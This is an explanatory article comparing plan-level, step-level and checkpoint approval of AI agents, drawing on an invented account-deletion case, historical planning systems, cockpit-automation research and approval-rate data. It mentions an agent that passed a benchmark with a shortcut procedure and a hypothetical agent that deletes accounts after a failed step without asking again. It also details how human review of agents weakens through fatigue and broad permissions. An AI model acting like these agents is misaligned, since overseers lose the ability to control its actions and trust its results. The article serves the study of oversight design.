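# Approving an AI agent's plan or its individual steps

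## What does a person approve: a plan, a step or a checkpoint?

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as searching a database, editing files, running commands or sending email. It can do most of this while the person it works for is busy with something else. Some of these actions destroy data or spend money, so most agent products stop at some point to ask permission. The developer decides whether the agent shows its whole plan before it starts and asks for approval once, asks before each risky action, or stops at agreed points to show the work so far.

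Agents usually ask for approval of individual actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, catalogued 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause during a task for a person's decision, most often over one command or one call to an outside service. Approval of a whole plan was much rarer. Their commercial example is Devin, a coding agent that submits a plan for review and later the finished code. A reviewer sees different things in a plan than in a single action, so it is not obvious which arrangement protects the user better.

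### From a request to forty tool calls

Consider an invented case. The manager of a support team tells an agent to delete the customer accounts that have been inactive for two years and to notify their owners. The agent can reach the customer database and the company's mail system. It writes a plan:

1. Find out how the database records customer activity.
2. List the accounts with no activity in the past two years.
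3. Take off the list any account with an unpaid invoice or an open support case.
4. Write the notice to the owners.
5. Send the notice to every owner on the list.
6. Delete the accounts on the list and write a report.

The agent makes forty tool calls to carry out these six lines. A tool call is a structured instruction in which the language model names a tool and fills in its inputs. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then produces the next call. Thirty-eight calls read tables, count rows, filter the list, draft text or check results. Call 36 sends the notices and call 37 deletes the accounts.

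The plan can change while the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop: it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. In the post's example, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap. The agent does not know what the cap is, so it asks whether it may fetch the company's expense policy, a step that was not in the original plan, before it tries again.

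In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same process as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t, the agent picks an action aₜ given its internal state hₜ, its current observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The formula has no separate term for a plan that the user has approved. Such a plan is just more text in hₜ that influences the next action, unless the developer turns it into a constraint. The observation is also partial. For instance, a tool's state may become visible only after a successful call, which is too late for anyone who judged the plan beforehand.

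So the manager's request goes through two conversions, from goal to plan and from plan to tool calls, and either can go wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They argue that older tools take over an action, while an agent also takes over discretion, the judgment about how to do the job. They expect better agents to still fail, but less often, and warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise because its users grow complacent.

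In the account example, the first conversion has to settle what "inactive" means. Suppose the agent uses the date of the last login. A customer whose software collects data through an automatic connection every night may not have logged in for three years, so that customer ends up on the list. The second conversion can turn a sound plan into a wrong tool call. For example, the login field may be empty for every account that came over from an older system, and the agent's query may treat an empty field as "never logged in". Chen and colleagues insist on separating where a failure becomes visible from where its cause came in. Here the cause enters somewhere in the first twenty calls, and the damage happens at call 37.

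Passi and Singh report a real case of the second kind from a computational biology laboratory. An agent was asked to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The researchers expected it to compute an average for each fly and then average those results. Instead, it used one heavily labelled fly as a proxy for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the result fell within the benchmark's tolerance and passed. Someone who checked only the goal, the expected plan and the final number would have found nothing wrong. This single incident doesn't show how often agents do this, but it does show that an agent can follow a bad procedure even when the plan is good and the result looks correct.

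### What the manager sees

Plan-level approval means that a person reviews and accepts the agent's plan once, before execution starts. The manager reads the six lines and can object that line 3 should also spare accounts under a legal hold, or that owners need thirty days between the notice and the deletion. She cannot see the list of accounts because it does not exist yet.

Under step-level approval, a person accepts or refuses a single action just before the agent takes it. At call 37, the manager would see something like a one-line database command that removes every customer whose number appears in a temporary table. According to Wang and colleagues, the prompt in most products shows the raw command at most. The manager would know exactly which operation comes next but very little about how the agent filled the temporary table.

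She answers forty such prompts if every call triggers one, but only two if the agent asks just before consequential steps. A consequential step is an action that is hard to undo or that affects money, data or other people. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research prototype of an agent that works with a person, a language model decides which actions qualify. Its instructions require human approval for any action that is irreversible or potentially harmful or impactful, such as submitting a form, sending an email or making a purchase. Typing an ordinary search query does not need approval, and the model should ask when in doubt. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also sorts actions by reversibility and impact, and sends to a human only those that fixed rules have neither blocked nor allowed.

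It can be hard to tell which actions are consequential, because the same command may have different effects in different systems. Deleting 4,812 accounts is irreversible in one database but a minor nuisance in another that keeps deleted records for a month. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists how to reliably recognize consequential actions among its open questions.

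A checkpoint is a point chosen in advance at which the agent stops so a person can review its work so far. In this example, the natural place is after line 3, when the agent has finished the list but has not yet sent or deleted anything. The manager sees 4,812 accounts with their last login dates. If she expected a few hundred, she will look again because of the number alone. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes a similar pattern, in which the agent acts first and a person inspects the results before the agent commits or continues. The review distinguishes this from an escalation trigger, which halts the agent when a risk signal appears, such as low confidence or contact with sensitive data. An escalation is not a checkpoint in the sense used here because nobody chooses its moment in advance.

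| Form of approval | When the agent asks | What the manager sees | What a yes permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-level | Before call 1 | Six lines of text | All forty calls |
| Step-level, every call | Before each of the forty calls | One call at a time, mostly database queries | That call |
| Step-level, consequential steps only | Before calls 36 and 37 | The mailing, then the deletion command | That call |
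| Checkpoint after line 3 | After call 29 | The list of 4,812 accounts | Calls 30 to 40 |

### When the agent asks, and how much the answer covers

*Externalization in LLM Agents* frames the design problem as where to put the gates and how much autonomy to grant between them. These are separate decisions, because a pause triggered by a small action can lead to an approval that covers more than that action. Wang and colleagues code them separately, with one dimension for the trigger that makes the agent pause and another for the granularity of the approval.

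The "always allow" button shows why. Many products offer it alongside yes and no, and it makes the agent remember the answer. Suppose the manager has approved eight harmless database queries and clicks "always allow" at the ninth. If the product stores that permission for the whole database tool, the deletion at call 37 runs without asking her. She was asked about a single read-only query and had no reason to expect that her answer would also cover deletions. Wang and colleagues point out that every "always allow" click widens what the agent may do without asking, and that only two of the 21 products they studied offer any way to narrow it again.

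Approval requested early can also cover very little. The manager may accept the six lines as a description of the approach, while the product still stops for her approval at calls 36 and 37. Seeing a plan is also different from approving it. Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. A "consultant" comments on the plan and the agent revises it. An "approver" signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck. At that level, the agent displays its plan only for transparency and doesn't ask for a response. A "collaborator" edits the plan directly and takes over some of its tasks. An older term for this kind of collaboration is mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program both propose, change and accept parts of one plan.

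A step has no natural size either. Chen and colleagues contrast agents that operate a screen by mouse and keyboard with agents that issue commands, where one instruction combines many small operations and carries more authority. An agent that ticked boxes on an administration page would need thousands of clicks to remove 4,812 accounts, while the agent in the example needs one command. With step-level approval, the manager would face a flood of trivial questions in the first case and would approve or reject the entire deletion in one decision in the second.

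### Anthropic's argument for asking about the plan

Anthropic's products let users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". In an April 2026 post, the company calls this intuitive for simple tasks. But when a task takes dozens of actions, the repeated prompts cause friction and users sometimes tune them out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore has a Plan Mode, which first shows the whole plan for the user to edit and approve. The user can still intervene later. In Anthropic's experience, users most want to exercise judgment on overall strategy.

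Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that follows many requests for approval. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. If that happens, forty prompts may protect the manager less than two would.

The other claim is that users prefer to judge strategy, but that preference doesn't show that the errors are in the strategy. The manager might read the six lines with interest, improve the wording of the notice, and still have no way of knowing that accounts from the old system will end up on the list. The April post gives no figures for either claim. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans, which fits the argument. But a user can reject a plan out of taste, and most of the prompts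 were probably for safe commands. The figures also come from the company that sells the product. Its case for plan approval is best treated as a hypothesis to test against experiments and usage data, and three measures can cover most of that testing.

*Attention load* is the number of reviews a person must make and the time and effort each one takes. A plan review and a checkpoint review each count as one review, but 4,812 rows take longer to read than six lines. Keeping complete records does not remove this load. Passi and Singh describe a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone who wanted to audit the answer had a 7,230-word log to read.

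*Detectability* is how likely a reviewer is to notice a given problem from what is on the screen at a given moment. It depends on both the problem and the moment, so no form of approval has a single detectability score. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a type of problem that a prompt for one action almost inevitably hides, because each action is allowed but the last one completes a sequence that the user's policy forbids. For example, the support team's agent might be allowed to read customer addresses and to use an outside mailing service. If company rules forbid sending customer data to outside firms, uploading the addresses to that service breaks the rules, but a prompt that shows only the upload looks routine.

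*Execution drift* is a difference between what the agent does and the plan the person approved. Researchers also measure *plan compliance*, the degree to which an agent's recorded actions follow the plan it received or declared. Drift is not always a fault. The agent with the receipts had good reason to leave its plan, and it stopped to ask first. Its question was a request for *re-approval*, which an agent makes when it needs to depart from what the person accepted. Drift becomes a problem when the agent doesn't ask. If the mail server refuses the notices at call 36 and the agent deletes the accounts anyway, a manager who approved only the plan learns of it from the report or from her customers. A manager with step-level approval still gets a prompt at call 37, but that prompt may well show the deletion command without mentioning the failed mailing.

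## What did earlier systems show about people and machines planning together?

People were approving machine-made plans long before language models existed. From the 1990s on, researchers built programs that planned evacuations, rover activities and aircraft descents, and each program needed a person's agreement at some point. Some researchers also tested whether people understood what they were agreeing to.

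### Negotiating a plan in conversation

George Ferguson and James Allen of the University of Rochester built a series of planning assistants that users could talk to. A large transport problem has too many parts for a person to work through by hand. A program can handle the scale, but it usually has an incomplete description of the starting situation, and human planners make many decisions by intuition that nobody can quantify. Ferguson and Allen therefore split the work between the user and the program. In TRAINS, the earlier system, the user said where the trains had to go, the program proposed routes on a map, and the user objected or asked for another route. The developers deliberately weakened the route finder so that users would have to contribute.

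Its successor was TRIPS, The Rochester Interactive Planning System. Ferguson and Allen (1999) describe an assistant for transport logistics that combined spoken dialogue with graphical displays. At demonstrations, they let visitors try it with only basic guidance. In Allen and Ferguson (2002), the task is to evacuate a fictitious island.

Suppose the user wants everyone out of a coastal town by evening, and the program proposes two trucks on the coast road. The user says the bridge may flood and asks about helicopters. The program works out the new schedule and reports that the evacuation would finish an hour late. The user then keeps one helicopter for the hospital patients and sends the trucks by an inland road. To follow this conversation, the program has to recognize that "what about helicopters?" changes one part of one candidate plan and leaves the goal alone. Allen and Ferguson gave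 this job to a separate layer between the part that managed the conversation and the part that did the reasoning.

By the end, the user has accepted the plan in small pieces and knows which alternatives she turned down and why. The support manager in the account example gets six finished lines and no alternatives. The demonstrations show that people with little training could negotiate a plan with a program in a small, invented world. They don't show how valuable it is to plan this way, or whether the negotiated plans had fewer mistakes.

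### One planning day for a Mars rover

MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan GENerator) did the same kind of work on a real mission. NASA landed the rovers Spirit and Opportunity on Mars in January 2004, and the operations staff used MAPGEN to build a plan for each rover for each Martian day. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, in *MAPGEN*, describe it as an existing editor, in which people laid out activities and modelled the rover's resources, joined to a constraint-based planner, which searches for a schedule that follows every rule in a given list.

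A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, and the team on Earth could communicate with each rover only during short periods. The team therefore couldn't confirm a rover's steps one at a time and had to decide on a whole day's work in advance.

The planning day started with the data the rover had just sent back. Engineers worked out the rover's condition and how much energy it would have. Scientists asked for more observations than it could carry out. An operator loaded these requests into MAPGEN, along with rules such as photographing a rock before the grinding tool touched it. MAPGEN then proposed start times and left out lower-priority requests that didn't fit.

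Next, the operator changed the proposal. She could drag an activity to another hour, and the software shifted others to keep the plan within the rules. She could also drop a request or force one in for a reason not written into the system. Operators tended to let the planner place a few activities at a time, because a complete plan generated all at once was hard to understand.

The team reviewed the finished activity plan in a meeting. Engineers then translated it into sequences of commands, checked those, and took them to another approval meeting before transmission. The equivalent for the support manager would be to approve the six lines and then have specialists check all forty tool calls before the first one ran.

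The rover's job was to execute the sequences. On some drives it chose its own path around rocks, and it could stop when it detected a fault, but it couldn't add an observation to the day's plan. If a drive ended short of its target, the team found out from the next batch of data and planned from there, so the end of each Martian day worked much like a checkpoint.

In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe the deployed system's capabilities and shortcomings. MAPGEN stayed in use despite those shortcomings. In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, Bresina (2007) reports more than two years of operation and says that the lessons influenced M-SLICE, the ground system intended for the next rover mission. This is good evidence that trained staff can work with a planner every day under time pressure. It doesn't show how much the human changes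 improved the plans, because no rover ran on unedited plans for comparison.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

The rover team reviewed every plan, but an assistant on an office computer has to decide whether to bother its user at all. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His prototype, LookOut, read incoming email and helped enter meetings in the user's calendar.

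Let G mean that the user has a certain goal, here to put a meeting in the calendar, and let E be the evidence, such as the text of the message. The program estimates the probability p(G|E), which can be shortened to p. It also needs a utility u for each combination of what it does and what the user wants. If A is the action, the expected utility of acting is:

EU(A|E) = p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, ¬G)

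The symbol ¬ means "not", so u(A, ¬G) is the utility of acting when the user did not want it. The formulas for doing nothing (¬A) and for asking (D, for dialogue) have the same form. The program calculates all three and chooses the highest.

Here is a small case with invented utilities:

| | User wants the meeting entered | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Enter it | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
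| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the program is 80% sure that the user wants the entry, acting is worth 0.80, asking 0.86 and doing nothing 0.52, so it should ask. With these utilities, it should do nothing when the probability that the user wants the entry is below 0.375, act when it is above 0.875, and ask in between.

If a mistaken action is far more harmful, with a utility of −9 instead of 0, the program should ask unless it is about 99% sure. This is the reasoning behind asking before consequential steps. The more harm a mistake would do, the more certain the agent should be before it acts alone. A patent application that Horvitz filed in April 1999 includes both an automatic action and a suggested action that runs only after the user approves it.

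The rule works for one decision but is much less helpful for forty that depend on each other. For example, a wrong list of inactive accounts does no damage by itself, so under the rule, the agent runs the query that produces the list without asking. At call 37, the agent has to judge whether the manager wants the listed accounts deleted. She asked for exactly that, so p looks very high. The doubt about empty login fields arose twenty calls earlier, when a mistake would still have done little harm. Unless the agent keeps track of that doubt, it has almost no effect on either calculation.

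Small risks also add up. If an agent is 99% likely to be right at each of forty steps, and the errors are independent, all forty are right only about 67% of the time, even though every step is above the threshold of 0.875. In practice the errors are often not independent, which can make one early question very valuable. If the manager explains what "inactive" means before the first query, she may prevent the same mistake in every later step. A utility assigned to one step omits these later effects unless someone works them out, so later researchers have modelled when to ask questions across whole tasks.

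The table also gives a question the same utility whether it is the user's first or thirtieth, even though approval fatigue makes the thirtieth answer less careful. The values 0.9 and 0.7 are reasonable only if the user's answer is usually right, and aviation researchers had good reason to study cases where it is wrong.

### Consent and exception

Under management by consent, the machine can't act until a person explicitly agrees, whereas under management by exception it can start an action on its own and the person has to step in to stop it. Step-level approval is management by consent for single actions. Plan-level approval starts with consent but then often resembles management by exception, because the agent keeps going unless the user interrupts.

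*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly favored management by consent, in which automation acts only after the pilot approves, most often because it left them in control. They leaned towards management by exception, in which automation acts unless the pilot objects, when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review of aviation research, concludes that coordination between people and machines breaks down mostly under high workload, under time pressure and in unfamiliar situations. The pilots would therefore give up approval in advance in some of the situations where they most need to catch mistakes. In the survey, 78.2% of them said that automation had surprised them at some point.

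Management by exception makes it hard to decide when to interrupt. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would handle the exceptions. They gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers imagined incidents to resolve together. Stepping in early was attractive but hard to justify, because it reduced the number of aircraft the airspace could handle and added to the controllers' workload. Stepping in late was just as difficult. A user watching an agent work has a similar choice. If she stops it at the first odd query, she may waste an hour of good work, but if she waits until the problem is obvious, the notices may already have gone out.

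*Teammates Instead of Tools*, a later experiment with drones, compared consent, a veto and two lower levels of autonomy at which identifying targets was mainly the person's job. Performance, stress and workload scores were better with consent or a veto than at the lower levels. Stress was slightly higher with a veto than with consent, and some participants disliked only reviewing the drone's choices. So consent can take little enough effort to be practical, and people may like it better. We can't tell from either finding whether they notice when the machine proposes something wrong.

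### Pilots who agreed to the wrong thing

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict between what the pilot should have wanted and what the automation was about to do. The pilots had to notice the conflict and refuse or intervene. The researchers also studied the effects of time pressure and of how the cockpit displayed information.

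Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, divide the conflicts into two groups. A goal conflict is a fault in the instruction itself. An implementation conflict occurs when the instruction is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way that the pilot did not expect or want. The same distinctions fit the support team's task, with invented examples in the last column:

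| Conflict | In the cockpit | In the account task |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance contradicts another flight constraint or a regulation | The request violates a rule about keeping customer records |
| Impossible goal | The clearance is to descend to an altitude above the aircraft | The agent must notify owners who have no address on file |
| Does less than expected | The automation carries out only part of the clearance | The agent skips accounts with two owners |
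| Does more than expected | The automation changes the runway and deletes altitude limits | The agent deletes the accounts and their old invoices |
| Does it differently | The automation uses a method the pilot did not want | The agent treats an empty login field as "never logged in" |

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

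When a pilot selects a new landing runway, the flight computer in some aircraft deletes the altitude limits she entered for the old approach. Its designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, so the old limits would no longer apply. But sometimes air traffic control only moves the aircraft to a parallel runway and expects the pilot to keep those limits. She confirms that the new runway is in the computer, but nothing prompts her to check the limits, because she didn't ask the computer to change them. The aircraft then misses an altitude that air traffic control assigned.

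According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits mostly look for specific signs that the system is doing what they expect, and no longer scan all the instruments in turn. This works well for noticing when something expected fails to happen, but badly for noticing an extra action, because the pilot has no expectation that would lead her to check the right display.

People may also miss an error even after finding the right display. Olson describes a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still missed the error on it. The page was full of numbers that looked alike. Users could miss errors in the same way when an agent asks for permission by displaying a long command.

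In a 1999 simulator study, some pilots had a system that automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer and autopilot controls. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed, they were slow to respond correctly, and some tried to troubleshoot an autopilot they thought was faulty. Entering the numbers by hand was tedious, but it had apparently made pilots think about their altitude before agreeing to a clearance.

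Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), found that poor detection went with high trust in air traffic control, as might be expected, but also with low trust in the automation. Telling users to be suspicious of their agent may therefore not help much if they still don't know what to look for.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were less likely than those with fewer or more hours to notice inappropriate behavior by the automated clearance system. Olson suggests that they had forgotten part of their initial training and had not yet flown enough to make up for it. Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem, since crew members tend to share the same understanding of the situation and catch relatively few of each other's errors.

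Time pressure is probably harmful because people in a hurry use less of the available information and examine it less thoroughly. The evidence outside aviation is less clear. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants compared faces with the help of a simulated recognition system and relied on it more when they had less time. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced their accuracy by 44.4% under high time pressure, 45.3% under medium pressure and 31.1% under low pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. Most participants failed to overturn the system's errors even when they had the most time.

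The evidence does not show that pilots are simply better at judging plans than steps. Olson mentions a study of a flight planning aid that did not account for where dangerous weather was heading, and pilots still often followed its risky suggestions. He also cites work by Hahn and Hansman suggesting that automation can free pilots to keep track of the general route and the hazards along it. In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) tested pilots' awareness by sending them unacceptable clearances and recording whether they noticed. Less work on details can leave pilots more attention for the plan, but the plan still has to include the facts they need to judge it.

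### Choosing how much to specify

The pilots could accept or refuse what the automation offered. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a different arrangement, called a playbook, in which the person decides how detailed an instruction to give. The name comes from team sports, where a coach can call a play by name and leave the rest to players who have practiced it, or change one player's part without changing the others. Miller contributed *Playbooks & Policy for Keeping Operators in Charge* to the 2005 ICAPS *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*.

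Designers first write a set of plays, each of which breaks a task down into smaller tasks and lists the permitted ways to do them. The operator and the software share this structure. An operator of several drones might assign them to watch a road until dark and specify nothing else. She could also choose the aircraft, draw the route for one of them and leave the altitudes open. A planning program fills in whatever she left out, within the limits of the play, and alerts her if it can't meet her instructions.

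With a playbook for account clean-ups, the support manager could call the standard play, or keep it but define "inactive" herself as no login and no data transfer for two years. Unlike choosing between plan-level and step-level approval, this lets her put her effort into the part she knows most about. It may also help with the pilots' problem, because someone who has specified a detail herself knows what to expect and has a better chance of noticing if the result is different.

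But she can only specify a detail if she knows it matters. A manager who has never heard of the older system won't write a rule about its empty login fields. The method also requires designers to write the plays in advance, but people often use a language-model agent because nobody has written a procedure for the task.

### When the plan is text and the reviewer is an ordinary user

The finding about unexpected extras probably applies even more strongly to language-model agents. The pilots had trained on their aircraft, and its automation had a fixed set of functions. An agent with access to a command line can do almost anything the account permits, and its user may have no training at all. She is also likely to check whether the agent did what she asked and overlook what else it did. However, we can't assume that the manager would perform as the pilots did, because they had to respond during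 a descent and she can usually respond to a plan later.

MAPGEN's success is harder to repeat. Its plans consisted of activities with times, resource estimates and explicit rules, so the software could check every change a person made. Programs that execute formal plans can also compare the conditions a step requires with the actual situation, which is called execution monitoring. The manager's six lines lack this structure. Software can't check "take off the list any account with an open support case" until someone has defined which records count as open cases. The rover team also had specialists who translated the approved plan into commands and checked the translation, whereas the agent in the account example translates the plan itself while it works.

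Language models have one large advantage over the older machines because they can discuss a plan in ordinary language. Olson writes that cockpit automation could not recognize the operator's goals, explain its own, clear up an ambiguous instruction or warn that it was near the limit of its abilities. He illustrates the problem of ambiguity with the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 on its way to Cali, Colombia. Controllers cleared the crew to fly directly to a point called Rozo. The crew entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the opposite direction. The computer turned the aircraft almost completely around without querying the instruction. The crew took nearly a minute to notice, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

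A language-model agent might well have asked whether the crew meant to turn away from their destination. But an agent asks only if something seems ambiguous or out of place. The faulty login query runs without an error, so neither the agent nor the manager has an obvious reason to question it.

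## How much attention does each kind of approval take?

To catch the faulty login query, the manager has to spend attention that she also needs for her other work. A rough formula for the time an approval scheme takes her is:

T = n · (t + r)

Here n is the number of requests, t is the time she spends on each one, and r is the time she then needs to get back into what she was doing. The formula leaves out how carefully she checks each request, and she can become less careful as n goes up.

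The timings in this table are invented, with r set at one minute:

| Form of approval | Requests | Time on each | Time to resume other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-level, every call | 40 | 8 seconds | 40 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| Step-level, consequential steps only | 2 | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Checkpoint after line 3 | 1 | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 11 minutes |
| Plan-level | 1 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes |

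The manager answers all forty confirmations in 5 minutes and 20 seconds, only slightly longer than the plan review takes. Interruptions account for almost all of the difference between 45 minutes for step approval and 6 minutes for plan approval. If she only watches the agent, she loses no time to interruptions (r = 0), but she has to sit at her screen for the entire run.

The number of prompts is a poor guide to the time they take. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who decided on every action took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. For another group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions. This removed 44% of the prompts but only 16% of the time, probably because those prompts were the easy ones. People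 who wrote four general rules beforehand saw about 11 prompts each, but when the time spent on the rules was included, they didn't reliably save time compared with those who decided on every action.

The plan-level row also assumes that the manager stops paying attention once she has approved the plan, but many users keep watching. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output after delegating a task and intervened when needed.

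### Getting back to other work

Research on interruptions explains why r is longer than the time it takes to look away and back. In Altmann and Trafton's 2002 model of memory, a goal that someone sets aside fades, so she needs a cue to resume it. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, a 2008 experiment by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, interrupted participants made up the lost time by working faster, but they reported more stress. *Omo* (2026), which describes software for returning to work that agents have continued in the user's absence, cites both studies.

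Estimates of how long programmers take to recover from an interruption are much higher than one minute. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites estimates of 10 to 15 minutes for someone fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes for someone working on architecture or security. *EditFlow* (2026) cites a finding that an interruption rate of only 10% can nearly double the time a task takes. Both papers' figures come from research on interruptions in general.

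Such estimates shouldn't be multiplied by forty, because the manager would give up on the agent long before she lost 6 hours and 40 minutes to confirmations at ten minutes each. A practitioner quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) felt that prompts defeat the point of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Someone prompted that often is more likely to keep the agent's window open, or to let the agent wait until she has finished something else. But if she keeps checking whether it is waiting, she interrupts herself. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* also mentions a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones.

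Plan approval usually comes at a better moment than step approval. The manager has just typed her request when the six-line plan appears, so the task is still on her mind. The request to approve call 37 arrives whenever the agent reaches that call, perhaps while she is on the phone with a customer. The advantage shrinks if the agent spends twenty minutes on research before it submits a plan.

### What the approval rates show

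In August 2026, Anthropic published a 97% approval rate for prompts and a 39% rejection rate for plans. An approval rate doesn't measure how many dangers people miss, though Anthropic took the 97% as a sign that many people click reflexively. Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous and users refuse 2% of the harmless ones for other reasons. A reviewer who catches every dangerous command then approves 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.0% of all prompts, while one who catches none approves 98.0%. An earlier Anthropic post gave the approval rate as 93%, and the four-point rise could come from safer commands as easily as from less careful users.

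Users' changes to their settings are better evidence that the prompts wear them out. In Anthropic's August data, 62% of users had at some point switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, which could otherwise number in the hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Reading such prompts more carefully doesn't help much, because a short command that runs a script can look routine whatever the script contains.

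People also say that they read selectively. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests for Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how carefully people read. Most respondents (76.6%) also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. So the manager may click through thirty-eight harmless calls and still check a request to delete something.

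A plan gives the user more to object to than a prompt does, so the difference between the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for prompts doesn't mean that people examine plans thirteen times as carefully. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each line of a six-line plan, independently of the other lines, they would reject 17% of plans. With an 8% chance per line, they would reject 39%.

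Besides taste, users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or because it reminds them of something they forgot to mention. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users pushed back in roughly 46% of turns. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers intervene mostly because the agent has misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). The 39% is good evidence that users engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they spot a hazard in one.

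### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Researchers have to plant a hazard to measure how often people notice it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

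Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, so it had an interest in showing that manual review fails. The testers were also not working on their own code. Someone who approves a destructive command in a test environment may be careless, or may have correctly concluded that nothing there is worth protecting. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is assessing them.

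The fall from 17% to 5% also calls for some caution, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random point. Even if it did, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may include more people who click quickly.

The study's main limitation is that nobody in it approved a plan. People reviewed steps badly under these conditions, but the study doesn't show whether they would have reviewed plans any better. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about the security of coding agents, agreed with the general point that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He also noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

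People did much better in Yan's experiment. Participants who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. But seven of the 18 actions did this, the prompts described them in plain language, and the session took about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers had to find one bad prompt in a session that could include more than 50. Yan's results also don't show that fewer prompts make people more careful. The group that saw 10 prompts blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the group that saw 18. Eight more prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

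### Why forty looks are not forty chances

One might still hope that forty weak checks add up to a strong one. If each look at a problem has a probability p of catching it, and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one catch in n looks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 13.6%, ten looks would catch the problem 77% of the time.

But the looks aren't independent when the same person does all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reviewer in five pays attention throughout a session and catches a visible problem 68% of the time at each look, while the other four approve without checking. Averaged over all five, a single look still catches the problem 13.6% of the time. Ten looks catch it only 20% of the time, because extra prompts don't make the other four pay attention.

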